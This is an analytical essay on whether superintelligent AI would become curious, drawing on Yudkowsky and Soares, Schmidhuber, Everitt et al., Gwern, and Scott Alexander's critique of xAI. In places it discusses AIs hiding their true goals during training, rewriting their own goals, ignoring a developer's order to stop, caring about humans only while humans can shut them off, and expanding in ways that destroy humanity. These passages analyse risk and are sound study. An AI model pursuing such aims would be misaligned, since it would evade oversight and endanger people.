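Designing a reward that leads to real discovery is hard, but it may be unnecessary. If curiosity is convergent, a sufficiently intelligent machine will become curious whatever reward its designers chose. Even the machine that makes roof tiles would care about galaxies it could never reach. Successionists would then not need to worry about whether AI developers will pick the right reward and get it to work.

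### Knowledge with unexpected uses

The best case for convergence starts from the fact that nobody can predict every use knowledge will have. The mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote in 1940 that no one had yet found a warlike use for number theory. By the end of the 1970s, cryptographers had based a new kind of code on it, and armed forces now use such codes too. People had studied prime numbers for more than two thousand years, mostly because they found them interesting. An agent that learned only what it expected to use would probably not have studied them.

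Suppose that one odd observation in 10,000 leads to something worth a million points, the others lead nowhere, and following one up uses up 10 points. An investigation then brings in 100 points on average, so an agent should follow up every oddity it sees. But after 1,000 investigations, there is about a 90 percent chance that it would have found nothing and be down 10,000 points. If it judged only by its own record, it might well give up. An agent that enjoyed investigating would carry on, and after 100,000 investigations it would almost certainly be millions of points ahead.

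Theoretical work gives this some support. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), idealised agents that seek only knowledge learn about their environment more effectively because they concentrate on exploring. These agents have no other goal, though, so the result doesn't show whether curiosity would help a machine with a different goal. Schmidhuber makes the broader claim that "every intelligent system interested in achieving future goals" should be motivated to look for shorter descriptions of what it has observed.

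Animals are further evidence, since many species investigate new things without knowing why it is useful. In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that curiosity probably evolved because creatures that took no delight in learning would have missed crucial information that turned up in surprising places. They grant that a superintelligence would give itself a delight in discovery if the only alternative were to have no interest in learning anything, but they think there are other alternatives.

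### Investigating without being curious

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author and colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had made the basic point two years earlier. Soares (2023), in *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, separates three things that people call curiosity:

- something people enjoy and care about for its own sake
- a drive that evolution used to make animals behave in useful ways
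- the useful behaviour itself, such as noticing a surprise and studying it until it makes sense

He thinks an AI will probably need curious behaviour to achieve anything difficult. It doesn't follow that the AI will have the drive behind that behaviour, or care about discovery for its own sake.

Soares compares this to survival. A robot can't fetch the coffee if a truck has run it over, so a robot whose goal is to fetch coffee will stay out of the road. It can do this without a survival instinct or fear of death, by rejecting any plan in which the truck hits it. People also sometimes investigate only as a means to another goal, as when a commuter learns the timetable just to catch the train.

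Yudkowsky and Soares consider the objection that a machine without curiosity would miss knowledge whose use nobody can foresee. In their example, a curious person might dig up an odd-looking patch of dirt for no particular reason and find buried treasure, while a machine that calculated the benefits would seem to have no grounds for digging. They reply that people's feeling that some things are worth investigating also comes from experience, in this case their ancestors'. A strange squawking in the bathroom makes people very curious and a discoloured patch of ground makes them slightly curious, but nobody wakes up curious about why their hand is still attached to their wrist.

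A machine could study cases like these and conclude that certain kinds of oddity are worth checking even when it can't say what it might find. If it knew that one patch in 500 hid treasure worth 2,000 points, but not which ones, it could work out that digging would be worth 4 points on average. It would dig wherever digging used fewer than 4 points, and would revise the figure as it went along.

This also answers much of the argument about rare discoveries. The agent that gave up after 1,000 failures made a statistical mistake, because 1,000 failures can't rule out a one-in-10,000 chance of success. A machine that had read the history of mathematics would know that a subject can look useless for centuries and then become extremely useful, and it could set aside some time for subjects that look useless now. In a completely unfamiliar situation, it would have little evidence to guide it, but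 a curious agent would be no better informed, because its tastes also come from the past.

Those tastes can be quite wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people long accepted an angry Thor as an explanation of lightning, and that students often find the real explanation boring because it involves so much math, even though it is far more useful. Human curiosity evolved long before science and hasn't had time to adjust to it. A machine that estimated the usefulness of knowledge directly could adjust much faster.

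They think calculation is the most likely method for a superintelligence, but they don't claim that every AI will use it. They say that something other than calculation or human curiosity will probably be what first drives AIs to investigate. They are more confident that AIs won't care about human-style curiosity in particular.

### When exploring stops paying

The calculation they have in mind has a standard form. Before choosing an action, an agent can ask how much better it would expect to do if it first learned the answer to some question:

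value of information = average result of the best choice after learning the answer − average result of the best choice without it

The first average weights each possible answer by how likely the agent thinks it is. If no answer would change the agent's choice, the value is zero.

Suppose an agent has two levers. The first always gives 5 points. The second has a 30% chance of being a lever that always gives 10 and a 70% chance of being one that always gives 0. An agent that doesn't know which kind the second lever is should pull the first and get 5. An agent that knows will get 10 in 30% of cases and 5 in the other 70%, for an average of 6.5. Knowing therefore adds an average of 1.5 points per pull.

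The only way to find out is to pull the second lever once. That pull pays 3 points on average, so it costs the agent 2 points compared with the safe lever. With N pulls left, the agent compares

3 + 6.5(N − 1) with 5N

| Pulls left | Try the second lever | Stay with the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 16 | 15 |
| 10 | 61.5 | 50 |
| 100 | 646.5 | 500 |

Trying the second lever is worthwhile when at least three pulls are left. This is a simple example of the exploration-exploitation trade-off, the choice between learning more and using what one already knows. With a hundred pulls left, the agent tries the second lever first and could easily seem curious. It then stops exploring and pulls the better lever for the remaining ninety-nine.

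An agent that valued finding out for its own sake would behave differently near the end. If it counted the discovery as worth 3 points, it would try the second lever even on its last pull, because 3 + 3 is more than 5. That choice would get it 2 fewer points from the levers on average. The curious agent, unlike the calculating one, will give up points for knowledge it can't use, but an observer couldn't tell the two agents apart when many pulls remain.

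Yudkowsky and Soares describe the same pattern on a far larger scale. They imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake but can't work out the ideal recipe in advance. It might spend a million years using up one of its billion galaxies to try every plausible kind of cheesecake once, along with every technology that might help. Once further improvements became negligible, it would turn the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that until the end of time. It would know that a human would find this boring, and it wouldn't care. They don't expect any real AI to want only cheesecake, but the example shows that a machine can explore for a million years and then stop for good.

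Exploration stops in the lever example because there is nothing left to learn. *Exploration Unbound* (Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy, 2024) describes a case where there is always more to learn. A student guesses the digits of π, and a teacher pays for each correct sequence and charges for each wrong one, with larger sums for longer sequences. If the payments have an upper limit, then once the student's best choice is to repeat the digits they know, it will be the best choice every day afterwards, because repeating them teaches the student nothing that could change the decision.

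Without an upper limit, this can be a bad mistake. Arumugam and colleagues prove it for a similar game with an endless random sequence of whole numbers. The best strategy in that game never stops exploring for good, but it doesn't explore all the time either, because an agent that always explores never collects the rewards for what it has learned. In one version, each further correct number doubles the reward, and a wrong guess loses half of what the right one would have earned. They conjecture that over very long periods the best strategy comes close to exploring half the time.

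The cheesecake eater therefore stops exploring partly because Yudkowsky and Soares assume there is a limit to how good cheesecake can get. That seems fair for cheesecake and roof tiles, since only so much matter is within reach, but it might not be for a goal such as proving ever deeper theorems. The universe may also change in ways that force a machine to keep checking what it knows, as the agent would have to if somebody occasionally rewired the levers. Machines without any curiosity might thus go on exploring much longer than the cheesecake example suggests. But they would explore only for the rewards, and would stop if the rewards stopped growing.

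### Adding curiosity and giving it up

A machine that can rewrite its own program could make itself curious, but hearing how enjoyable curiosity is might not persuade it to. To show why, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI whose only goal is to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. It can correctly predict that if it changed itself to pursue happiness, it would be happy and wouldn't want to change back. But it can also predict that it would then spend some of its resources on being happy and make fewer cubes. Since it judges the change by the number of cubes, it declines.

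The same goes for curiosity in a machine that already investigates whatever seems worth investigating. They compare it to a pill that delights people whenever they open a car door. People open car doors to get into cars, and someone who took the pill might stand in the car park opening and closing the door instead of driving to the shops. The curious agent with the levers has a milder form of this problem, because it wastes its last pull.

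The claim that a machine wouldn't add curiosity to itself seems right, at least for one that can plan well. Calculating the value of information takes time, so a machine with too many questions to consider might do better with a rule of thumb, such as looking into anything that surprises it twice. But it could adopt the rule without coming to value surprises. People often need to enjoy an activity to keep it up, so they try to get interested in things that are good for them, but a machine that can follow its plans wouldn't need to do this.

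Yudkowsky and Soares also think that an AI which started out with a curiosity drive "might well choose to replace it" with a more efficient calculation. This claim is harder to defend. If the AI investigates only because that helps it make cubes, it should welcome any method that works better. But if it values discovery for its own sake, it would count the replacement as a loss, because its future version would make fewer discoveries. It should therefore keep its curiosity, for the same reason that the cube-making AI would not change itself to be happy.

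*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes such choices mathematically. It compares three kinds of agent that can change their own goals at any time. The table applies its results to an agent whose goal is discovery.

| How the agent judges a change to its goals | Likely effect on its curiosity |
|---|---|
| By its present goals, taking into account how the change will affect its behaviour | It stays curious |
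| By the goals it will have afterwards | It adopts a goal that any situation satisfies |
| By its present goals, but without realising that its behaviour will change | It may lose its curiosity by accident |

Everitt and colleagues prove that the first kind of agent changes itself only in ways that leave it acting as well as before, judged by its original goals. Suppose an AI gets 100 points from tiles and 50 from discoveries. If it deleted its interest in discovery, it might get 120 from tiles, but it would make only a few discoveries incidentally, worth perhaps 10. Judged by its current goals, its score would fall from 150 to 130, so it would keep its interest in discovery.

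The agent that judges by its future goals is the dangerous one. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that discovers a bug which lets it set its own goal. It rewrites the goal so that every situation counts as perfect, and then has no reason to play chess. A curious machine of this kind could just as easily stop investigating the universe. A related risk is that a machine will keep its goal but feed itself false evidence, though Ring and Orseau argued that knowledge-seeking agents would mostly avoid this. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) cautions that those agents have very specialised goals and ways of valuing the future, so a machine with a mixture of motives might be more prone to it.

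The theorem also assumes that the agent is perfectly rational and knows what each change would do to it, conditions no real machine will meet. And it guarantees only that the agent will preserve what it values. Designers sometimes make an agent explore by having it choose a random action now and then, which usually lowers its expected score. Everitt and colleagues point out that even an agent of the first kind may then modify itself to stop exploring, because exploring was never its goal.

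So the claim about replacement holds for curiosity that is only a method, but mostly fails when curiosity is a final value. Yudkowsky and Soares nearly concede this in a footnote, where they say that the pressure towards efficiency applies to AIs that don't "otherwise prefer" to investigate in an emotional way. A machine might also stop feeling a thrill at each new puzzle, and calculate which experiment would teach it the most, while still wanting to learn for its own sake. Many successionists would presumably be content with that.

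### Learning before it can plan

One commenter on Soares's post agreed that a machine that is already superintelligent could use planning to decide when to investigate, but asked, "how do you get there?" A machine early in its training has no good model of the world, so it can't judge which answers are possible or how valuable they would be. The commenter expected powerful AIs to have curiosity drives by default, because they add to the reward signal and let a machine improve through free play.

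The extra signal might help when a reward is hard to reach. Suppose a machine has to pass through ten rooms to reach a reward. Each room has four doors. One leads onward and the other three lead back to the start. A machine that chooses doors at random will reach the reward about once in a million attempts, and until it does, it has no evidence that any door is better than another. If it also gets a small reward for seeing a new room, it can learn the route one door at a time.

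Experiments support the general idea. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, distinguish the designer's goal from the reward the agent works for, and show that an agent with limited abilities can serve the designer better if the two differ. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* summarises the limits they tested, which included planning only a few steps ahead and wrongly assuming that the agent could see everything relevant. Well-chosen rewards helped in each case. For example, a reward for making a discovery can lead an agent that plans only three steps ahead to pursue it, even if the discovery's benefits are ten steps away.

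In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis, Barto and colleagues considered this from an evolutionary perspective. They asked which built-in rewards would make an agent most successful across many environments, and found that the best ones can include rewards for behaviour with no immediate benefit.

*MetaCURE* (2020) describes a system that has to work out what each new task requires. In one test, a simulated cheetah had to run at an unknown target speed and got informative rewards only when it was already close to that speed. The researchers found that an intrinsic reward for curiosity was critical for efficient exploration, although on this test the exploring part of the system did better still when it was also rewarded for the task. It was also critical to train a separate part, which did not receive the curiosity reward, to use what the exploring part had found.

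These findings are good evidence that curiosity helps limited machines learn. But if it helps because a machine can't plan far enough ahead, it should help less as the machine gets better at planning, and may eventually get in the way. No machine will ever plan perfectly, though, so the need for curiosity might never vanish entirely.

### Animals and neural networks

The pseudonymous writer Gwern doubts that machines need such a drive even while they are learning. In a comment on Soares's post, which he republished as *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, he argues that curiosity emerges only in particular combinations of agent and environment. The environment has to contain something new that the agent can learn, but not so much that learning is hopeless. The agent must be able to remember what it learns, use it, and live long enough for the benefit to outweigh the effort of learning. This would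 explain why plants are never curious and why the young are more curious than the old. Gwern adds that herbivores aren't very curious, though young cattle often seem curious about people who cross their field.

Gwern thinks that many machines won't meet these conditions. Each generation of kittens has to learn to pounce through play because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into them. The makers of a robot cat could copy a trained network into every new body, and it would need only seconds or minutes to adjust to small differences between bodies. Robots could also pool their experience directly, learn in simulations, or learn from the enormous record of what humans have tried, including hundreds of thousands of years of video of people doing foolish things.

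A large group of robots could even explore without any member of it being curious. Gwern suggests giving each robot one hypothesis about the world, chosen at random but with likelier hypotheses chosen more often. The robot acts as if its hypothesis were certain until it succeeds or is destroyed, and the shared model learns from the result. Each robot would be a fanatic, and the group would explore very well. (For a single agent that draws a new hypothesis each time, this method is known as Thompson sampling.)

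Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested some of the same conditions. They trained a small language model to choose among three levers, each of which paid out with a fixed but unknown probability. They also trained it to cross an icy grid and reach a goal quickly without falling into holes. The model earned rewards only for the task, not for exploring. The levers or the grid could change after each round, and the researchers varied how many rounds each version lasted on average. A score of 0 means the model did no better than random choice, and 1 means it did as well as an agent that knew the best actions from the start.

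| Average rounds before a change | Levers | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.05 |

When the world stayed the same for long enough, the model tried various options first and then settled on good ones. On the levers with 30 rounds, it beat Thompson sampling, which scored 0.61. When the world changed after every round, what the model had learned was useless by the next one, and it did about as badly as random choice. Memory mattered just as much. When the model could see only the last 32 symbols of its history instead of 1,024, its score on the levers fell to about zero. On the grid, where each round takes longer, a cut to 256 symbols was enough to lower its score from 0.67 to 0.12.

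A model trained only on the current round's reward explored the levers about as well as one whose training also counted rewards from later rounds. This surprised Rentschler and Roberts, who had expected the model to explore only if later rewards counted, since the benefits of exploration come later. The first model's early choices varied with the details of its history almost as if they were random, and became steadier as evidence came in, much as in Thompson sampling. On the grid, leaving later rewards out of training lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.41.

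These results show that exploration can emerge without being rewarded, under roughly the conditions Gwern described. They don't settle the argument about training, because the model learned from records of random actions and never had to find the first rewards for itself. Random actions are good enough with three levers or a small grid, but in the ten rooms they would have succeeded once in a million attempts. Gwern's substitute, the record of human experience, is much richer. But it would help a machine less with questions that no human has investigated, which are the ones successionists most want their successors to pursue.

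### Drives that outlast their purpose

Developers may well decide that a curiosity reward is the cheapest way to train a capable machine. Gwern's *'RL exploration' directory* lists a 2025 paper on a "general exploratory bonus" for training language models with human feedback, and another on getting language agents to explore by training them across many tasks, so researchers are still pursuing both approaches. If a curiosity reward works best, competition between developers could make it common even if none of them cares what happens to the galaxy. Curiosity would then be widespread among AIs because of how people train them, not because intelligence requires it.

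Developers could also switch the reward off once the machine could plan its own learning. Its curiosity might not disappear, since people still enjoy finding out things that are of no use to them. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that something similar might happen to language models, which could come to value useful strategies for their own sake. They also say that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts and desires about which information is worth having.

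The levers show how this could happen even without a curiosity reward. Suppose that in training the agent always has at least a hundred pulls left. An agent that calculates the value of information will try the unknown lever, and so will an agent that simply likes trying unknown levers. Both earn the same rewards, so training favors neither. Which one the developers get may depend on which is easier for a neural network to learn, and liking unknown levers is probably simpler than calculating the value of trying them.

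If the liking became a final value before the machine could rewrite itself, the reasoning of Everitt and colleagues suggests that the machine would then protect it. This seems to be the most promising route to a curious superintelligence that nobody deliberately designed. But the machine would be protecting whatever value training happened to produce, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that value is very unlikely to match human curiosity exactly. An agent that came to like unknown levers, for example, might be interested in the stars only as material for building more levers.

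## What curious machines would do in space and with humans

Schmidhuber also expects machines to go to the stars for material, a forecast he gave several times in 2017 and again in 2024. In his forecast, artificial scientists that set their own goals will at first mostly solve problems that people care about. Schmidhuber (2024) said in *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* that they will then go "to the place where most of the physical resources are" and build bigger AIs, more robots and factories that copy themselves.

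That place is space, because Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017) reports his prediction that AIs will start expanding this century and cover the whole galaxy within a few hundred thousand years, travelling by radio at the speed of light. He predicts that humans won't be able to follow.

Radio works only if there is a receiver at the other end, so the first machines would have to travel physically. The far side of the galaxy is roughly 75,000 light years away. To get there in 300,000 years, they would have to average a quarter of the speed of light, more than 4,000 times the speed of the Voyager 1 probe. This would not violate any known law of physics. Schmidhuber predicts that AIs will then fill the visible universe over tens of billions of years, which is too optimistic. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so even a ship that left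 today at almost the speed of light could never reach anything now more than about 16 billion light years away, which is about 95 percent of the visible universe.

### Expansion without curiosity

The machines in this forecast need not be curious once they leave. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, and that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means, such as acquiring resources. The machine that makes roof tiles would therefore build the same factories as Schmidhuber's artificial scientists and head for the same stars. People who watched AIs spread across the galaxy would not learn much from that alone about whether anything of the human project was continuing.

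Observers would learn more from what the machines did at each stop. A curious machine might make a detour to a dead star that offered no useful energy, or leave a planet with strange microbes intact even though the planet would have made good raw material. Even this wouldn't prove that the machine was curious, because one that cared only about tiles might expect to learn some useful chemistry from the microbes.

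Schmidhuber welcomes the expansion for another reason. In Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*, he said people should be delighted to help the universe towards "a higher level of complexity". But complexity doesn't require curiosity either, since a galaxy of rival tile factories, each with its own fleets, spies and suppliers, could be extremely complex.

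Curiosity might even keep machines at home. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter, who worked with Orseau on knowledge-seeking agents, describes two ways machine intelligence could grow. An outward explosion turns more and more matter into computers, while an inward one gets more and more computing out of the same matter. Hutter observes that humans used to explore outwards but now increasingly explore virtual worlds. Exploring further out, in the deep sea or space, is expensive, and people can make virtual worlds as interesting as they like. Machines could choose virtual worlds for the same reasons.

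Distance is another reason for curious machines to stay near Earth. A machine that sent a probe from here to the centre of the galaxy would wait at least 52,000 years for the first report. If it halved the value of a reward for every thousand years of delay, the report would be worth less than a quadrillionth of an equally good discovery made today. A copy of the machine could travel with the probe and switch itself off on the way, but the original would gain almost nothing by sending it. The original could instead learn a lot about the galaxy with large telescopes, or turn to mathematics, which requires no travel.

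Hutter points out that inhabitants of a virtual world who know the program that runs it have no fundamental laws left to discover there. Curious machines that wanted to discover new physics would have to study the world outside the simulation.

### Whether the motive would survive

In 2011 a blogger emailed AI researchers to ask about the risks of their work. Schmidhuber's reply, published in XiXiDu (2011), *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, includes a passage from one of his papers. He thought attempts to make all AIs provably friendly were doomed. Once somebody published a practical recipe for a self-improving AI, many people would use it with many different goals. Which goals helped their AIs to multiply would then depend on physics and the supply of resources. As for which values are good, he wrote that the survivors "will define this in hindsight, since only survivors promote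 their values".

That may accurately predict what the survivors would believe, but it gives people no reason to welcome them, since the tile-makers would likewise approve of tiles if they won. The future of curiosity would also depend on a contest whose outcome Schmidhuber doesn't claim to know.

Hutter argues that in a society of competing AIs, those whose goal is to acquire computing resources will tend to get more of them than those with other goals. He expects these AIs to spread and the others to perish, whatever goals people gave the first generation. More resources wouldn't end the competition, because the AIs would soon use those up too.

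How quickly this happens depends on the share of resources used on curiosity. Suppose two kinds of AI start in equal numbers. One kind uses all its resources to copy itself and doubles in each round. The other uses a share of its resources on questions with no practical use, so it grows by a factor of 1.98 if that share is 1 percent, or 1.8 if it is 10 percent. The table gives the curious kind's share of the population.

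| Rounds | Curiosity costs 1% | Curiosity costs 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 47% | 26% |
| 37 | 41% | 2% |
| 100 | 27% | 0.003% |
| 500 | 0.7% | practically 0 |

Only 37 doublings separate one star from more than 100 billion, about the number in the galaxy. Curiosity that uses few resources could therefore survive the settling of the galaxy quite well. The danger to curiosity is greater afterwards, when every star has an owner and one kind of AI can grow only by displacing another. That contest could last for billions of years.

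These calculations understate the disadvantage of curiosity if the first machine to arrive at a star can keep it, because speed would then matter as well as the number of copies. A fleet that was 1 percent slower would reach the far side of the galaxy 3,000 years late and might find nothing left to claim. But the calculations also leave out any protection for the losers, and AIs that could make and enforce treaties might leave each other's stars alone.

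In a 2004 essay, "The Future of Human Evolution", Bostrom considered where this kind of selection could lead. He thought much of the meaning in human life lies in things people enjoy for their own sake, including scientific discovery, humour, art and sport. The taste for such things helped our ancestors, but he saw no guarantee that it would go on helping. In one of his scenarios, uploaded minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules because these are more efficient, until nothing conscious remains. In another, they stay conscious but do only repetitive work, because minds that spend time on play lose out to minds that only work.

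His remedy was a singleton, a single decision-making authority at the highest level, which could be a world government or a dominant AI. It could control how its members reproduced and competed so that the most ruthless didn't take over. Schmidhuber doesn't expect humans to create one. He said in 2024 that there is "no 'us'", only eight billion opinions, and that no great power will stop developing AI weapons while its rivals continue. AIs might be better at creating one among themselves. Hutter suggests that a well-regulated society of AIs might amount to a single mind and be much more peaceful, though he thinks it might have to severely restrict its members' freedom or creativity. A singleton could protect curiosity for a very long time, but only if it valued curiosity when it took control.

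### What discovery is worth to a competitor

Curiosity could still help an AI outgrow its rivals, because investigating odd things may lead it to a better engine or a new source of energy. Schmidhuber similarly argues that AIs without the freedom to set their own goals won't become as smart as those that have it. If curiosity slows growth by 1 percent, its discoveries need to raise growth by only slightly more than 1 percent for curious AIs to grow faster than the rest. Interstellar distances would also help them, because a rival 1,000 light years away couldn't copy a discovery for at least 1,000 years.

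This is a good reply as long as important useful discoveries remain, and it fits human history, since societies that did more science generally became more powerful. But physics limits how useful knowledge can be. If a solar collector captures 25 percent of the light, engineers can improve it up to fourfold. Once it captures 99 percent, they can gain only about 1 percent more. No ship will go faster than light, whatever its designers learn. As machines approach these limits, they gain less and less from research, while their telescopes and laboratories still use matter and energy.

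Nobody knows how long it would take to learn nearly all the useful physics. Machines that think much faster than people might do it in, say, 10,000 years. If they travelled at a quarter of the speed of light, they would by then have spread no more than 2,500 light years from Earth. Almost all of their expansion would happen after discovery had stopped giving them much of an advantage.

Hutter gives a reason to think that some research would continue even then. He suspects that intelligence has an upper limit, and that a tiny advantage might still decide which agents near that limit survive. Competitors might therefore never stop looking for slightly better engines and weapons. They would also keep studying each other, because their rivals would keep changing. The galaxy would then contain an enormous amount of inquiry, mostly engineering and espionage. Machines would have little reason to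 find out how the first galaxies formed or whether a frozen moon had once had life, unless they wanted to know for its own sake and had the resources to find out.

So competition favours curiosity early on, when nobody knows what will be useful, but may select against it later. Successionists who want inquiry to continue for billions of years need either a world in which useful discoveries never run out or a way to protect curious machines from less curious competitors.

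### How long humans would stay interesting

Schmidhuber thinks humans will fascinate curious machines only for a while. He told The Hindu that in the long run AIs would be "much more interested in others of their kind", would emigrate to where the resources are, and would have very little to do with humans.

The loss of interest follows from his theory of boredom. It would probably happen even sooner than he suggests, because a curious agent of his design goes wherever it expects to make the most progress. If a machine could save a million bits a day by studying people and a billion by studying a newly built AI, it would switch to the AI before it fully understood people. There would always be more to learn about humans, who keep producing new songs, slang and quarrels, but AIs that rewrite themselves would presumably change much faster.

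Schmidhuber expects some interest in human civilisation to last. He bets that AI scientists will be "super interested in how they emerged" from it, although only specialists, the "AI historians", will want all the details. By his count, civilisation began about 13,000 years ago. That is roughly a millionth of the age of the universe, so he thinks civilisation will look like a flash.

That kind of interest wouldn't necessarily help living people, because historians can work from records. At Schmidhuber's figure of 100,000 bits per second, everything a person sees, hears and feels in 80 years would take up about 30 terabytes, which fits on one or two of today's largest hard drives. A machine could keep that recording without keeping the person alive. The recording wouldn't show how the person would have behaved in a different life, but historians of Rome work with the same limitation.

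In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidhuber gave another reason why machines would be more interested in each other than in humans. He said most beings are interested mainly in those similar to themselves, because they share goals and can either collaborate or compete. Politicians are interested in other politicians, and frogs in other frogs. This interest in whoever can help or get in the way has little to do with learning. By this reasoning, a superintelligence would stay interested in humans for as long as they could switch it off.

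### Frogs and ants

Schmidhuber finds the machines' eventual indifference reassuring. When The Hindu asked whether AIs might exterminate us, as happened to the Neanderthals, he said no, because people are much smarter than frogs but don't want to wipe them out, and there are still lots of frogs. He made the same argument about ants to BCG, adding that all the ants on Earth still weigh about as much as all the humans. Ants are certainly plentiful, but the entomologist Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues estimated in 2022 that they weigh about a fifth as much as humans.

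The comparison does answer the fear that a superintelligence would hate or enslave humans, since it would have no obvious reason to do either. Schmidhuber rightly makes fun of the film *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people alive as a source of energy. But in the same answer he admitted that humans are responsible for "the accidental extermination of a lot of species", including some we don't know exist. He thereby concedes most of what a worried person would argue, because extinction is equally final whether or not anyone intends it.

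Frogs are an especially poor comparison. Humans have spread a deadly skin fungus around the world, largely by trading in amphibians. The ecologist Ben Scheele and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the disease had contributed to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species, 90 of which had probably died out. Hardly anyone wanted this to happen, and many of the people who bought the animals were fond of them. There are still lots of frogs because there are thousands of species, some of which do well near people. Humans are one species on one planet, so we should compare ourselves with a single species of frog, and quite a few of those have died out.

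Schmidhuber's better argument is that the machines will leave Earth. He told The Hindu that we should fear those who share our goals and have to fight us to achieve them. Space has a billion times more sunlight than Earth, so AIs would have little reason to fight us. But they would start on Earth and build their first factories from its materials. Hutter expects machines in an outward explosion to compete with ordinary humans for resources. The humans could perhaps flee for a time, until the machines expanded too fast for anyone to escape.

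Machines that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth and lose less than a billionth of their energy. Whether they did so would depend on whether they cared about humans at least a little, because machines that didn't care at all would have no reason to give up even that much, and Earth would freeze. Curiosity would have to provide that concern if nothing else did.

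### A curious AI that spares humans

Elon Musk hoped that curiosity could lead AI to keep humans alive. When he presented his new company xAI in July 2023, he proposed to make its AI "maximally curious" and have it try to understand the universe. He thought such an AI would be "pro-humanity", because humanity is much more interesting than its absence and Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars. Musk was not a successionist then, whatever he meant by his 2026 post about a biological bootloader. He said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic.

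He preferred curiosity to programming morality into the AI, partly because programmers would have to decide whose morality to use. He also feared the Waluigi effect, named after Luigi's evil counterpart in the Super Mario games. The idea is that an AI trained to be good also learns what being bad would involve, so a small disturbance could turn it into its opposite.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander professes "deep affection" for the plan but makes two objections. One is that a maximally curious AI wouldn't be safe. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, he writes, but "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". The AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, or make half of humanity happy and use the other half as a control group. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of very contented rats to see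 what would happen, then gone back to other experiments, such as testing how long rats would struggle before drowning.

The AI might also be interested in the wrong things about humans, rather than the minds and cultures that people assume are most interesting. Alexander suggests that if fingerprints turned out to be harder to predict than cuisine, the AI might grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone sludge. He expects it would scan all humans, get rid of the originals, and run simulations until it had learned the general principles of intelligent life, then take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

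His other objection is that nobody knows how to make an AI maximally curious. As with the levers, an AI can behave curiously throughout its training and still have a different goal. An AI that explores the jungles of Guatemala, sends probes to Neptune's moons and passes every test might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, its easiest way to achieve that could be to empty the solar system, so that there were no atoms left to locate. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because they would complicate what it was studying.

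Alexander acknowledges that this second objection applies to any goal, but he thinks curiosity makes the problem harder. An AI that follows orders is useful in an office today, so developers can find its faults while it is still weak. A maximally curious one may prefer studying insects to doing office work. If Musk built an AI that followed his orders, he could tell it to be curious and then tell it to stop if it began dissecting people, but an AI that was curious from the start might ignore him.

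Alexander's first objection is strongest against an AI that values only curiosity. Most scientists are curious but wouldn't dissect their neighbours, because they have other values too. He agrees that understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI, as long as developers didn't rely on it to keep people safe. But then other values would have to protect people, and somebody would have to choose them, which is the decision Musk was trying to avoid. The Waluigi effect wouldn't favour Musk's plan either. Alexander sees little evidence for it, and if it were real, it could turn a curious AI into one that preferred moon rocks to people.

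Soares reaches a similar conclusion in a footnote to *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, where he writes that keeping humans around is "not the most effective or efficient way" to satisfy a curiosity drive. *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, also says that an AI that valued fascination would probably have better options. To be worth keeping for their interest, humans would have to be more interesting than anything else the machine could make from the same matter and energy, not just more interesting than bare rock. Human history has also happened only once, with no controls, whereas a machine that wanted to understand civilisations could create thousands of artificial ones and vary the conditions to see what changed.

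A curious machine would still have some reason to be careful with real people, even if it could simulate them. It would need to know a great deal about how they behave to make the simulations realistic, and it couldn't check the results against people it had destroyed. It might also expect to meet aliens one day, and life on Earth would be its only example of how evolution produces a species that builds machines. These are reasons to keep a detailed record and perhaps a small population for comparison, but not to let that population run its own affairs. The machine would also need fewer people as its simulations improved.

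## What present AI systems show about curiosity

Scott Alexander worried that an AI could behave curiously throughout training and still want something else. Researchers can already study this problem a little, because current AI systems explore unfamiliar environments and do research. But findings that people call evidence of curiosity may show different things. An AI may be able to explore when a task requires it, may habitually explore without being asked, or may value discovery for its own sake and give up other things it wants in order to find something out.

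A burglar who searches a house thoroughly has the ability to explore. A guest who can't help opening the cupboards has the habit, though perhaps only from boredom. Someone who spends their savings just to see the inside of a cave seems to hold exploration as a final value.

### Exploring when a task needs it

The clearest evidence of ability comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small two-dimensional games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Players get no instructions. According to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, after each action a model gets only a text version of the screen and its current level number, and it isn't told how it will be scored. Players therefore have to try actions to learn what they do, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people.

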